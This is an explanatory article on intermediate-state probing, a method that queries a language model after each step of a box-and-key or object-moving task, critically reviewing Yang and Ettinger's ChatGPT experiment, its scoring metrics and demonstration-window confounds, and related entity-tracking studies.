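# Intermediate-State Probing: Querying a Language Model After Every Step to Find Where Errors First Appear

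## What is intermediate-state probing, and why query a model after every step?

Intermediate-state probing tests whether a language model can follow a sequence of changes. The tester describes a small world, lists events that alter it, and asks the model for the complete situation after each event. A program applies the same events to produce the correct answers, so the tester can see at which event the model's answers first go wrong. Yang and Ettinger (2023) named the method in *Can You Follow Me?* and used it to test whether ChatGPT could keep track of which boxes an agent had opened and which keys it had taken. Other researchers had already been running similar tests on language models for a couple of years.

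A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It produces a likely next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats. The text it can draw on at any moment, called its *context window*, consists of the instructions, the events so far, and any earlier questions and answers that the tester has left in. The model does not necessarily keep a separate record of which object is in which box. It answers questions using the text, whatever its internal computations have extracted from that text, and general habits from training.

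The test is fairer than it may sound. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, point out that a transformer, the design behind the models they tested, can look back at any word in its context window. A model should therefore be compared with a person who can reread the page, not someone who hears the list once. Kim and Schuster had no trouble with their own task under those conditions, though they did not formally test other people. Every event is still in the text, so a model's wrong answer is not due to missing information.

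The *state* is the full set of facts that hold at a given point, and a *step* is an event or instruction that may change it. The *reference state* is the correct state, which a program or simulator computes by applying the steps in order. Testers often begin the prompt with a few *demonstrations*, which are steps shown with the question and its correct answer, so that the model picks up the format. A demonstration also gives the model a correct state to start from, which matters when scoring the opening steps.

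### Three boxes, four steps

Suppose Box 1 holds a book, Box 2 holds an apple, and Box 3 is empty. Four steps follow. The table shows the reference state after each step and the answers of two imaginary models. Contents are listed in the order Box 1 / Box 2 / Box 3, and wrong answers are in bold.

| Step | Reference state | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the bell into Box 3 | book / apple / bell | book / apple / bell | book / apple / bell |
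| 2. Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2 | apple / book / bell | **book / apple / bell** | apple / book / bell |
| 3. Put the coin into Box 3 | apple / book / bell, coin | **book / apple / bell, coin** | apple / book / bell, coin |
| 4. Swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2 | book / apple / bell, coin | **apple / book / bell, coin** | **apple / book / bell, coin** |

A tester who asks only at the end cannot tell these models apart, because both give the same wrong answer, with the apple in Box 1 and the book in Box 2. Querying after every step shows that the *first error*, the earliest queried step at which the answer differs from the reference state, occurs at step 2 for Model A and at step 4 for Model B.

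Model A's answer at step 4 is wrong, yet the book and the apple did change places between steps 3 and 4, as they should have. The final swap appears to have been correct but started from a state that was already wrong. Simply counting wrong answers would therefore give Model A three mistakes when it may have made only one.

A third model might ignore both swaps. Its final answer, with the book in Box 1 and the apple in Box 2, would still be correct, so a tester who looked only at that answer would give it full marks.

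The table can't show why a model went wrong. Model B's answers fit a model that applied the first three steps correctly and skipped the fourth. They fit equally well a model that never applied the steps in order and only detected that the text contains a swap between Boxes 1 and 2. This is true after step 2 and still true after step 4, so such a model would also be right after each of the first three steps and wrong after the fourth. Its fault would have been there from the start, and the second swap would have exposed it.

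It is easy to confuse the question of where wrong answers begin with the question of whether that place reveals their cause. Finding the place is mostly record-keeping, with some pitfalls, but identifying the cause takes further experiments.

### Asking a model and reading its activations

The method's name can mislead, because in much of the technical literature "probing" a model means studying its internal computations. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers for every token, called activations or hidden states. A researcher can collect these, label them with some fact about the text (such as whether Box 2 is empty), and train a small classifier, called a *hidden-state probe*, to predict the label from the numbers. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, if the classifier succeeds on examples outside its training set, that suggests the activations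 encode the fact. Researchers usually keep the probe very simple, often linear, because a powerful classifier might work out the answer itself instead of detecting something the model had already computed.

In intermediate-state probing, the tester asks the model a question in words and scores the reply. The method involves no classifier, so "intermediate-state querying" would have been a clearer name. Because it only requires sending text to a model and getting text back, outsiders can run it on a commercial system without access to its activations.

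Querying a model and probing its activations can give different answers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that could recover the right result of a calculation from a model's activations even when the model's own output was wrong. Such results do not necessarily mean that the model knew the right answer. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined the same kind of disagreement for factual statements and found that in many cases it arose because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers, not because they had a larger share of confident correct ones. Sometimes queries and probes did well on different inputs. In the three-box example, a wrong reply at step 2 shows that Model A did not produce the correct state when asked, but not that the state was absent from its activations.

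### Earlier experiments

The work that led to this method used both kinds of probing. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used hidden-state probes to measure how well a linear classifier could recover the state of a small world from the activations of two older models, BART and T5, after a series of instructions. One world consisted of seven beakers of coloured liquid to pour, mix and drain; the other was a text adventure game. The probe recovered the complete state from T5's activations 14.3% of the time for the beakers and 53.8% for the game. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the models represent a situation as it changes, but left open whether mistakes in a model's output come from mistakes in that representation.

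The same T5 probe was right 75.5% of the time when scored one beaker at a time, but this figure overstates its ability. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beaker states were identical to the initial state. Another 24.9% were beakers that had started with liquid and ended up empty, where an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to reveal the answer. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, the probe had to combine a starting state with later changes, and it was right in 3.1% of those cases. Anyone who queries a model after every step faces the same problem, because most facts stay the same at most steps and a model that copies the old state will get most of them right.

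Chess models can be probed without a classifier. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained models from scratch on the written moves of chess games. They gave a model the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game, followed by the square of a piece that could move next, and measured how often the model continued with a legal destination. A model that moves the bishop on f1 sideways to g1 is probably not tracking which piece is on f1. When the square was that of the piece that actually moved next, the model gave a legal destination 97.7% of the time after training on 200,000 games and 74.0% after training on 15,000. Restricting the model to the 50 most recent tokens lowered its accuracy, so it had also been using earlier moves.

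Kim and Schuster came much closer to querying after every step, and their box task is still the standard one. Each scenario has seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects, and twelve randomly chosen operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. They wrote a test item for every box at the start and after every operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 items per scenario. They designed the task to remove the shortcuts they had found in the beaker data. For instance, no operation empties a box outright, and a model can't guess which box a book or a bell should be in from the kind of object it is.

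They first compared GPT-3, two sizes of Flan-T5 and the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 consistently beat a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned in the same clause as the box. The others mostly repeated the initial description. Even text-davinci-003 became less accurate as the number of changes grew, though it still gave the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the same box.

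A design like this produces data that could be used to locate first errors, but Kim and Schuster used it to plot accuracy against the number of operations that had affected the queried box. Their curve groups together all boxes that had changed twice, for example, whether they were queried at step 3 or step 12. It therefore shows how difficulty grows with the number of changes to a box, but not where in a sequence a given run first went wrong.

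Yang and Ettinger's summary of these papers is more negative than the originals. According to the summary, Li and colleagues showed that models lack the ability to track states, Toshniwal and colleagues found that chess positions are difficult to track, and Kim and Schuster found that GPT-3.5 cannot follow changes. But all three papers reported at least partial success.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have since run the box task on newer models to study their internal workings, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that shuffling objects among abstract numbered locations is a poor stand-in for ordinary reading. When naturalistic stories replaced the boxes, models did far better than earlier studies had reported, including models much smaller than previously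 thought necessary, and people were far from perfect. Low scores on the box task may therefore owe a good deal to its artificial setup.

The nearest precedent for the procedure comes from psychology, and Yang and Ettinger do not cite it. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave models false-belief stories, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that someone else can be mistaken. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but cannot see inside. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 this story one sentence at a time. After each sentence, he measured how likely the model was to use "popcorn" or "chocolate" to complete a prompt about the bag's contents and another about what Sam looks forward to eating. He reset the model after each completion so that it could not read its earlier answers.

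The probability of "popcorn" as the bag's contents jumped to about 70% after the opening sentence and then climbed towards 100%. "Popcorn" was also the more likely word for Sam's belief at first, but the two words were about equal, near 50%, when the misleading label appeared in the story. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% once it was clear from the text that Sam could not see inside. When Sam opened the bag, "popcorn" became the more likely word again.

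Although these answers suggest that the model is following the story, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Ullman made small changes to such stories, such as making the bag transparent so that Sam can see the popcorn, and found many cases where GPT-3.5 failed to register that the belief should change too. Kosinski objected that a few selected failures reveal little about how often a model fails, and that the model might simply not understand transparency. In his revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), he added closely matched versions of each false-belief story in which the character's belief is true, and required a model to get all of them right. With the reworked stories alone, text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that produced the earlier curves, solved 60% of the tasks. With the matched versions added, it solved 20%, while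 the newer ChatGPT-4 solved 75%. A model can change its answer at exactly the right sentence and still fail most of the matched sets, so correct answers at every step need controls as much as wrong ones do.

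## How did the original experiment work, and what did it find?

Yang and Ettinger set their test in an escape-room story. An agent stands in front of some boxes, each with a key inside, and needs one of the keys to open the door, though the door is never mentioned again. At every step the agent opens a box and takes a key, and the model has to list which boxes are now open and which keys the agent has.

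The complete state consists of 20 true-or-false facts, one for each of the ten boxes and ten keys. All start out false. A step such as "Open BOX-4, obtain KEY-1" makes two of them true, and no later step reverses them, so six are true after three steps. The key's number doesn't have to match the box's number, so a model can't work out one from the other.

This world is simpler than Kim and Schuster's, where objects move from box to box. Because no step undoes another, the order of the steps doesn't affect the final state. A model can tell whether BOX-4 is open just by checking whether any step so far mentions opening it. Yang and Ettinger acknowledge that a simple text-matching program with a table could solve every instance. They see this as a strength, since a model with even a basic ability to track states should find the task easy. But it also means that a model could answer perfectly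 without tracking states at all, and that a wrong answer may come from overlooking a line of text rather than losing track of a state.

### What the model saw

In the main experiment, each prompt ended with a single question about the state after the last step. It had five parts:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Does the prompt give the correct state? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The story, the names of the boxes and keys, and the meaning of each symbol | No |
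| Step-0 | "Do nothing" | Yes, all 20 facts |
| Demonstrations | Open BOX-3 and take KEY-2 | Yes, after each step |
| Further steps | Open BOX-7 and take KEY-0 | No |
| Test step | Open BOX-1 and take KEY-5 | No, the model must list all 20 facts |

Yang and Ettinger used two, three or five demonstrations and chose the number of additional steps at random, from one to eight when there were two demonstrations and from one to five when there were five. They sent the whole prompt to ChatGPT as one message.

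They had also tried a mock conversation, in which the correct answers to the demonstrations appeared as if ChatGPT had written them. The scores usually differed by less than five percentage points. The mock conversation cost more, and OpenAI's server often failed to respond to it, so they kept to the single message.

The step "Open BOX-4" closely resembles the fact OPENED(BOX-4), so a model might produce the fact by copying the step or by relying on similar expressions in its training data. Yang and Ettinger therefore made a second version with invented symbols. In one prompt, jqC-3 is a box, bsS-2 is a key, and NvSWxzvJb(jqC-3)=True means that the box is open. The instructions explain the symbols, and each test instance has its own random set. The steps still contain English verbs, as in "Open jqC-3 and retrieve bsS-2", but these no longer resemble the symbols for the facts. A model can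 still match the names of the box and key, which appear in both the step and the answer.

Another control reverses the meaning of true and false. In one version, the instructions define OPENED(BOX-3)=False to mean that the box has been opened and OPENED(BOX-3)=True to mean that it has not. A model that still uses the usual meanings will get every fact wrong.

The other version puts the reversal into the English explanation, so that OPENED(BOX-3)=True means that the box has "Not" been opened. But the example printed in the paper also defines OPENED(BOX-3)=False as meaning that the box has not been opened, which, taken literally, leaves no way to report an open box. The mistake may be only in the printed example. If the prompts contained it too, ChatGPT could have learned the intended meaning only from the demonstrations, and its errors would be weak evidence of whether it can follow reversed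 instructions.

### Two ways to score an answer

*State-EM* is the share of individual facts that the model reports correctly ("EM" stands for exact match):

State-EM = facts reported correctly ÷ facts asked about

The paper calls each fact a "state". *Step-EM* is the share of queried steps at which the model reports every fact correctly. An answer that leaves out a fact counts as incorrect.

The paper illustrates this with four facts about two boxes and two keys. Only one fact is true, that the first box is open. The model correctly reports this but also wrongly reports that the agent has the first key. Three of its four facts are right, so State-EM is 75% and Step-EM is 0.

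Step-EM avoids the copying problem seen in the beaker task. A model that repeated the correct previous state would get 18 of the 20 facts right, so it would score 90% on State-EM but 0 on Step-EM.

### Results after the last step

The table shows ChatGPT's Step-EM followed by its State-EM. Yang and Ettinger used 50 samples for each setting.

| Instructions | Symbols | 2 demonstrations | 3 demonstrations | 5 demonstrations |
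|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | English | 22% / 92% | 34% / 93% | 36% / 95% |
| Normal | Invented | 19% / 92% | 22% / 93% | 52% / 96% |
| Reversed by adding "Not" | English | 10% / 77% | 6% / 75% | 0% / 84% |
| Reversed by adding "Not" | Invented | 13% / 89% | 20% / 90% | 12% / 90% |
| Reversed by switching true and false | English | 6% / 72% | 2% / 69% | 2% / 79% |
| Reversed by switching true and false | Invented | 19% / 85% | 14% / 87% | 12% / 89% |

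With English symbols, normal instructions and two demonstrations, ChatGPT reported 92% of the facts correctly but gave a completely correct state only 22% of the time. That works out to an average of about two wrong facts per wrong answer.

Yang and Ettinger attribute the high State-EM to how little the state changes at each step. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt doesn't contain the state just before the test step unless that step directly follows a demonstration. With two demonstrations, the last correct state in the prompt is between one and eight steps old. A model that copied that state would get 55% of the facts right on average. ChatGPT scored 92%, so it must have taken account of most of the later steps.

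The gap between the two scores is about as large as one would expect if the errors were independent. A model with an independent 92% chance of getting each fact right would get all 20 right 19% of the time. With a 95% chance, it would do so 36% of the time. When ChatGPT's State-EM was at those levels, its Step-EM was 19% to 22% and 36%, respectively. Its errors may not have been independent, but the low Step-EM can be explained without any special difficulty in putting the facts together into a coherent whole.

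Fifty samples is also a small number. A Step-EM of 22% means 11 correct answers out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%. The difference between 36% with English symbols and 52% with invented ones could easily be due to chance. Some settings seem to have had fewer than 50 usable answers, since scores of 19% and 13% aren't possible with exactly 50.

Reversing the instructions hurt performance more. With English symbols, Step-EM fell to 10% or less in every setting. In one setting, ChatGPT reported 84% of the facts correctly without getting any complete state right. Yang and Ettinger conclude that it was relying partly on the usual meanings of the symbols and not fully following the instructions. Its State-EM stayed well above the 0% it would have scored by ignoring the instructions and the 50% it would have scored by guessing, so it was following them at least partly.

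The invented symbols were meant to make the task harder, but ChatGPT often did better with them. This makes some sense with reversed instructions, because an invented symbol has no usual meaning for the model to fall back on. The advantage wasn't consistent, though. Compared with normal instructions, switching true and false left Step-EM unchanged at 19% with two demonstrations but lowered it from 52% to 12% with five.

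Yang and Ettinger also tried replacing only some of the English symbols. With five demonstrations, English labels for the facts and invented names for the boxes and keys gave a Step-EM of 74%, the highest in the experiment. The opposite combination gave 30%. Yang and Ettinger describe these results as very similar to those with fully invented symbols, which is hard to reconcile with a range from 30% to 74%. The choice of names could matter as much as anything else about the task.

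Irrelevant text mattered less. Yang and Ettinger added a random sentence from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, to each step. With English symbols, Step-EM fell from 22% to 18% with two demonstrations and rose from 36% to 44% with five, so ChatGPT could evidently pick out the relevant part of a step.

The comparison with other models was small. With English symbols and two demonstrations, the older text-davinci-003 had a State-EM of 96% and ChatGPT had 92%. With invented symbols, text-davinci-003 had 88% and ChatGPT again had 92%. Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, reached 32% at best. Guessing would give 50%, so Vicuna's score probably reflects formatting more than state tracking. Its answers were often incomplete or hard to parse, and State-EM counts a missing fact as wrong.

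### Results after every step

For intermediate-state probing, Yang and Ettinger used the same instances and asked for all 20 facts after every step except Step-0. They also queried the steps that had served as demonstrations, after removing the answers that would have revealed the result.

Both scores fell as the number of steps grew, and Step-EM fell much faster. With two demonstrations, Step-EM dropped from about 60% at step 2 to about 40% at step 3, whereas with five it was still about 60% at step 6. The decline appeared with both English and invented symbols.

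The final-query results give a rough idea of how far Step-EM fell after step 3. With two demonstrations, the test step was equally likely to be at any of eight positions, and Step-EM averaged about 20%. If ChatGPT scored 60% and 40% at the first two positions, it must have averaged about 10% at the other six. This assumes that querying every step didn't change the answers.

The later points on the curves probably rest on very few sequences. If Yang and Ettinger queried only the original 50, whose lengths varied at random, about six would have reached the last position with two demonstrations. One more correct answer would then raise Step-EM there by about 16 percentage points. The general decline is believable because it also appears at the early steps, which have more sequences, but small rises and falls near the end of a curve mean little.

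The curves show how often ChatGPT was right at each step, averaged over many sequences. They do not show where the first error occurred in each sequence, although the same answers could be used to find it. They also do not show why accuracy fell. As the steps accumulate, the text grows longer, the last correct state in the prompt is farther back, and more facts have become true. Yang and Ettinger tried to separate these possible causes by starting some sequences from a later state and by classifying how each fact changed from one answer to the next.

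They concluded that ChatGPT could not make effective use of everything in its context window, even though the whole history fitted inside it. That is a fair description of its behaviour on this task. They also drew a lesson for AI safety by comparing the initial facts to rules given to a chatbot at the start of a conversation, and the steps to changes that a user is allowed to make to those rules. A chatbot that loses track of boxes might also lose track of its rules, so they urged caution about Constitutional AI, an approach that uses written principles to guide a model's behaviour. The analogy is rather loose, because ChatGPT had to report 20 nearly identical facts without a mistake, and they never tested whether it obeyed a rule.

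### Did ChatGPT see its earlier answers?

Yang and Ettinger don't say whether ChatGPT could see its earlier answers during the step-by-step test. They could have used *separate queries*, each in a fresh prompt with the steps so far but none of those answers, or *in-conversation queries*, whose answers stay in the conversation. This matters because ChatGPT could have copied an error from an earlier answer if the queries were in-conversation, but would have had to make the error again if they were separate.

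The description of the main experiment suggests that the queries were separate. The prompt lists the later steps without answers and ends in a single question, and the step-by-step test reuses the same instances. This single-message format has no obvious place for ChatGPT's earlier replies. Even the mock conversation that Yang and Ettinger tried and rejected contained correct answers to the demonstrations, not ChatGPT's own.

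The README for the released code, Yang's *SituationalTesting* (2023), doesn't settle whether the step-by-step test used single messages or a continuing conversation. It confirms that the single-message format was the default and the one used in the paper. But it calls the step-by-step test "interactive debugging", which could suggest a continuing conversation, and the test has its own script. Yang warns that the script "will consume your budget very quickly", but that would be true of either format, since both require a query at every step.

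The experiment probably used separate queries, but confirming this would require the script or the original prompts. The paper's abstract announces the release of all prompts and responses, but in October 2023 the README still listed them as "under preparation" while Yang checked them for personal information.

### A record of a 2023 model

These scores are for ChatGPT as it was in 2023, when its context window held about 4,000 tokens. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), reprints the experiment and its results without adding newer models. It also keeps the faulty example in which true and false both mean that a box has not been opened.

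The dissertation's abstract concludes more broadly that "state-of-the-art models" struggle to keep track of a changing environment despite their massive context windows. Its introduction also attributes the errors to a "Lost-in-the-Middle" phenomenon, the tendency of some models to overlook information in the middle of a long text. The experiment didn't test this explanation, because it measured accuracy after different numbers of steps and didn't compare facts mentioned near the beginning, middle and end of the same prompt.

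Other evidence of improvement came before the dissertation. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on three tasks of their own and found that the models could track states, especially when the models wrote out their reasoning.

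## What happens when the queried step lies among the worked examples in the prompt?

When Yang and Ettinger went back to query ChatGPT after every step, the demonstrations already contained the answers to some of the questions. A question about step 2 doesn't test the model if the answer appears a few lines earlier, because the model can copy it.

Deleting that one answer would not have been enough, because later answers reveal earlier ones. An open box stays open in this world, so if the prompt lists BOX-4 as closed after step 4, it was also closed after step 2. A model could also work backwards from the state after step 3 by removing the box and key that step 3 mentions.

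When Yang and Ettinger asked about step *s*, they instead gave correct states only through step *s* − 1. This shortens the demonstrations only for queries within the *demonstration window*, the opening steps for which the prompt can supply correct answers. For later steps, the full set of demonstrations comes before every query, as in the main experiment.

### The prompts for steps 1 to 6

Take a sequence with five demonstrations, counting Step-0 ("Do nothing") as the first. Every prompt begins with the same instructions and then continues like this:

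| Query about | Steps with their correct states | Steps without a state | Last line before the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Step-0 | None | Open BOX-3 and take KEY-2 |
| Step 2 | Step-0 and step 1 | None | Open BOX-7 and take KEY-0 |
| Step 3 | Step-0 to step 2 | None | Open BOX-1 and take KEY-5 |
| Step 4 | Step-0 to step 3 | None | Open BOX-9 and take KEY-4 |
| Step 5 | Step-0 to step 4 | None | Open BOX-0 and take KEY-8 |
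| Step 6 | Step-0 to step 4 | Step 5 | Open BOX-4 and take KEY-1 |

The prompt for step 3, for example, lists all 20 facts as false after step 0, two as true after step 1, and four as true after step 2. Then it gives step 3, and ChatGPT has to list all 20 facts again. It can do this by copying the list from step 2 and changing two entries.

The same method works for every query up to step 5. It fails at step 6 because the most recent state in the prompt is the one after step 4, so ChatGPT has to add the effects of both steps 5 and 6.

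The *distance from the last reference state* is the number of updates from the last correct state in the prompt to the queried step. Here it is 1 for steps 1 to 5 and 2 for step 6. With *n* demonstrations, the distance at step *s* is 1 up to step *n* and *s* − *n* + 1 after that. The prompt contains *s* or *n* examples, whichever is smaller.

| Queried step | Two demonstrations: examples in prompt | Two demonstrations: distance | Five demonstrations: examples in prompt | Five demonstrations: distance |
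|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

A curve of accuracy by step number therefore covers two different tasks. At first, ChatGPT only has to apply one update to a correct state shown in the prompt, but later it has to combine two updates, then three, and so on. The first step after the window still needs only one update, so the task changes at the second. From there, accuracy will decline for any model that makes more errors when it has to combine more updates.

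The rule also prevents a wrong answer from carrying over to the next query in the window. For example, the prompt for step 3 contains the correct state after step 2, even if ChatGPT answered step 2 incorrectly.

The "two demonstrations" and "five demonstrations" settings are the same test at steps 1 and 2, because both give one example at step 1 and two at step 2. Any difference between the two curves at those steps comes from the particular sequences or from chance.

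### Does Step-0 count as a demonstration?

These tables depend on counting Step-0 as a demonstration, which Yang and Ettinger do not do consistently. The best evidence for counting it is their list of the steps inside the window, which has only step 1 for two demonstrations and steps 1 to 4 for five. Each is one step short of the number of demonstrations, which makes sense if Step-0 is the missing one.

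However, they also write that five demonstrations already provide about half of the final answers. Five steps that each open a box and take a key would settle ten of the 20 facts, whereas Step-0 and four such steps would settle only eight.

They also describe step 3, in the setting with two demonstrations, as "the second step preceded by a non-demonstration step". This is wrong whether or not Step-0 counts as one of the two demonstrations. If it does, step 3 is the first step to follow one without a demonstration. If it doesn't, step 3 directly follows a demonstration. They probably meant that step 3 is the second step without a demonstration, which is true if Step-0 counts. Yang's dissertation repeats the phrase.

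If Step-0 is not counted among the demonstrations, the switch to combining updates comes one step later in both settings. The comparison between step 3 with two demonstrations and step 6 with five is valid in both cases, because both steps come two steps after the last demonstration if Step-0 counts as one, and one step after it if Step-0 doesn't.

### Comparing two demonstrations with five

With two demonstrations, Step-EM had already fallen to 40% at step 3, but with five it was still 60% at step 6. Yang and Ettinger conclude from this that more demonstrations make ChatGPT better at tracking changes, but only temporarily.

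Part of this advantage comes from the numbering. With five demonstrations, ChatGPT does not have to combine updates until three steps later, so its accuracy would hold up for three more steps even if it learned nothing from the extra examples. Comparing the settings at step 6 would be unfair for the same reason, since ChatGPT has to combine only two updates with five demonstrations but five updates in the other setting.

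Comparing step 3 with step 6 removes this particular advantage. In both cases the prompt leaves one step without a state, and copying the last correct state would get 16 of the 20 facts right. ChatGPT still did better with five demonstrations, by 20 percentage points, but several other things differ:

| | Step 3, two demonstrations | Step 6, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the last reference state | 2 | 2 |
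| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 5 |
| Examples in which a box is opened | 1 | 4 |
| True facts in the last reference state | 2 | 8 |
| True facts in the correct answer | 6 | 12 |
| Step-EM | 40% | 60% |

The row about opened boxes may matter most. With two demonstrations, one of which is "Do nothing", ChatGPT gets only one example of a step changing the state, compared with four when there are five demonstrations. It might have learned the task better from those four, although the different balance of true and false facts could also have helped. The longer prompt evidently didn't cancel out the benefit. The number of steps can't explain the lower score, because the better result came after twice as many steps.

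The gap may also be due to chance. If Yang and Ettinger used only their original 50 sequences in each setting, about 44 would have reached step 3 with two demonstrations and 40 would have reached step 6 with five. A 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. In the code's README, Yang recommends at least 50 samples for stable results, and both points probably had fewer.

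Inside the window, the distance stays at 1 while the number of examples grows, so this should be a good test of whether more examples help. Yang and Ettinger found no steady improvement, which they contrast with ordinary training, where more examples usually improve results.

But the state also becomes more complicated as the examples accumulate. By step 5, the correct answer has ten true facts instead of two, and the prompt is longer. These changes could offset any benefit from the examples. Random variation can also hide a modest improvement, since with 50 sequences a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

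ChatGPT scored 60% at step 2 with two demonstrations, a result that deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The prompt contained the correct state after step 1, yet ChatGPT still made at least one mistake 40% of the time. Those failures can't come from losing track over a long sequence.

### Plotting accuracy against distance

The simplest improvement, which requires no new queries, is to plot Step-EM against the distance from the last reference state instead of the step number. Steps 1 and 2 with two demonstrations and steps 1 to 5 with five are then all at distance 1. Step 3 in the first case and step 6 in the second are both at distance 2. This removes the three-step head start and leaves only the difference in accuracy.

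This plot also loses some information. At distance 1, for example, it combines prompts that have one example and prompts that have five, and states that have two true facts and states that have ten. A tester should record the step number and the number of examples beside each score so that readers can separate these cases.

The tester could also give the same two examples before every query and start scoring at the first step after them. This avoids the s − 1 rule but loses the queries about the steps those examples cover. Alternatively, the tester could move the examples along with the query, always showing the correct states after the previous two steps. The distance from the last example to the queried step would then always be 1, so this would test whether the model can make a single update from increasingly complicated states, but not whether it can combine many updates.

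All these designs take the examples from the sequence being tested, so each example both shows the model how to answer and supplies a new correct state. Separating these two effects requires examples from a different sequence.

### Examples from a separate episode

In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) put one solved example from another episode in every prompt. In one of their tasks, three people stand in a line and swap places. The example shows a starting order, two swaps, a question and its answer. After it comes a new episode with its own starting order, zero to ten swaps, and a question about whether one person is to the left or right of another.

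The number of examples never changes, and the number of swaps equals the distance from the last reference state. All 50 episodes contain ten swaps, so the later scores are based on as many sequences as the early ones.

Asking before any swaps provides a control. GPT-3.5 was right 95% of the time there, so it could handle the question and the answer format. Its accuracy then fell to 54% after one swap and 48% after two, about chance level. GPT-4o scored at least 90% at every distance on all three of Rezaee and colleagues' tasks, though its replies tended to get longer as the sequence grew, even without instructions to show its reasoning. Yang and Ettinger did not query Step-0, so they had no equivalent control.

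The design's left-or-right question is a weakness. It has only two possible answers, so a model that has the order wrong will often answer correctly by chance. Asking for the complete order would fix this without changing the rest of the design.

In their box experiments, Tang and colleagues tested more directly whether such examples help. They gave models the same instructions with either no examples or two examples from a separate episode. One example asks about the boxes before any operations, and the other asks after six. The table shows how often the models gave the exact contents of a box, by the number of operations that had changed it.

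| Model | Examples | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 5 changes | 7 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 75.2% | 42.0% | 60.3% | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Two, each about one box | 91.3% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 69.4% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Two, each listing every box | 91.5% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 64.0% | 55.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | None | 31.6% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
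| CodeLlama-13B | Two, each about one box | 16.1% | 12.3% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Two, each listing every box | 20.4% | 37.6% | 12.3% | 12.6% | 8.3% |

Examples improved Llama's performance no matter how many times the box had changed, and they helped more after seven changes than after one. They can't have helped by providing a more recent correct state, because they describe a different set of boxes. This result is better evidence than the comparison between steps 3 and 6 that examples can teach a model how to do the task, and it gives no sign that the benefit is temporary.

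Examples about one box mostly made CodeLlama's answers worse. Examples listing every box helped in most cases, but not after a single change. Tang and colleagues found that, without examples, many of CodeLlama's errors came from failing to answer "nothing" when a box was empty. Only the longer examples include an empty box, which may explain part of the difference. CodeLlama may also have confused the boxes in the examples with those in the test, since both sets have the same numbers.

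Examples may change how a model reaches its answer as well as how often it is right. When CodeLlama had no examples, removing an object from one box also affected its predictions about other boxes. With two examples, this side effect largely disappeared in CodeLlama but remained in Gemma-2-9B. A tester who adds examples to make a task clearer may therefore study a somewhat different process.

The position of the examples can matter too. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) moved the same examples around in prompts for general tasks such as classification and multiple-choice questions. Placing them near the beginning usually worked best, but Llama 3 70B went from 21.5% to 88% on a set of maths problems when the examples came at the end. These were not state-tracking tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to state tracking.

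Still, it is a reason to keep the examples in one place. Yang and Ettinger couldn't do this because their examples were the opening steps of the story. As a sequence continued past the window, the question moved farther from both the examples and the last reference state. If the examples come from a separate episode, a tester can at least choose where to put them and leave them there.

### No examples at all

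A tester can also describe the task, give the starting state and ask the question without any examples. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a task in which people gain, lose and exchange points. One experiment asked 18 models for a person's score after it had changed once, twice or three times. Average accuracy was 53.3% after the first change, 36.4% after the second and 30.0% after the third. The prompts included later steps too, so the models had to stop at the right place.

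Here the starting score is always the last correct one in the prompt, and no example can give away an answer. The difficulty is getting the model to reply in the required format. Hou and colleagues allowed only 16 tokens and gave no credit unless the reply contained exactly one whole number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got none of the 60 main questions right under these rules, but got all 60 right when they allowed more tokens and asked it to work step by step, with the answer on the last line.

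An example of a one-number reply might have helped, but clearer instructions can partly substitute for one. When Hou and colleagues rewrote the instructions to require a number and no explanation, Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 correct answers to 52, still within the 16-token limit. Sonnet improved only from 0 to 11.

As a control, they also included questions about people whose scores had never changed. Models averaged 38% when asked about one such person, mostly because their replies were cut off. Without this control, readers could easily mistake much of the formatting trouble for poor state tracking.

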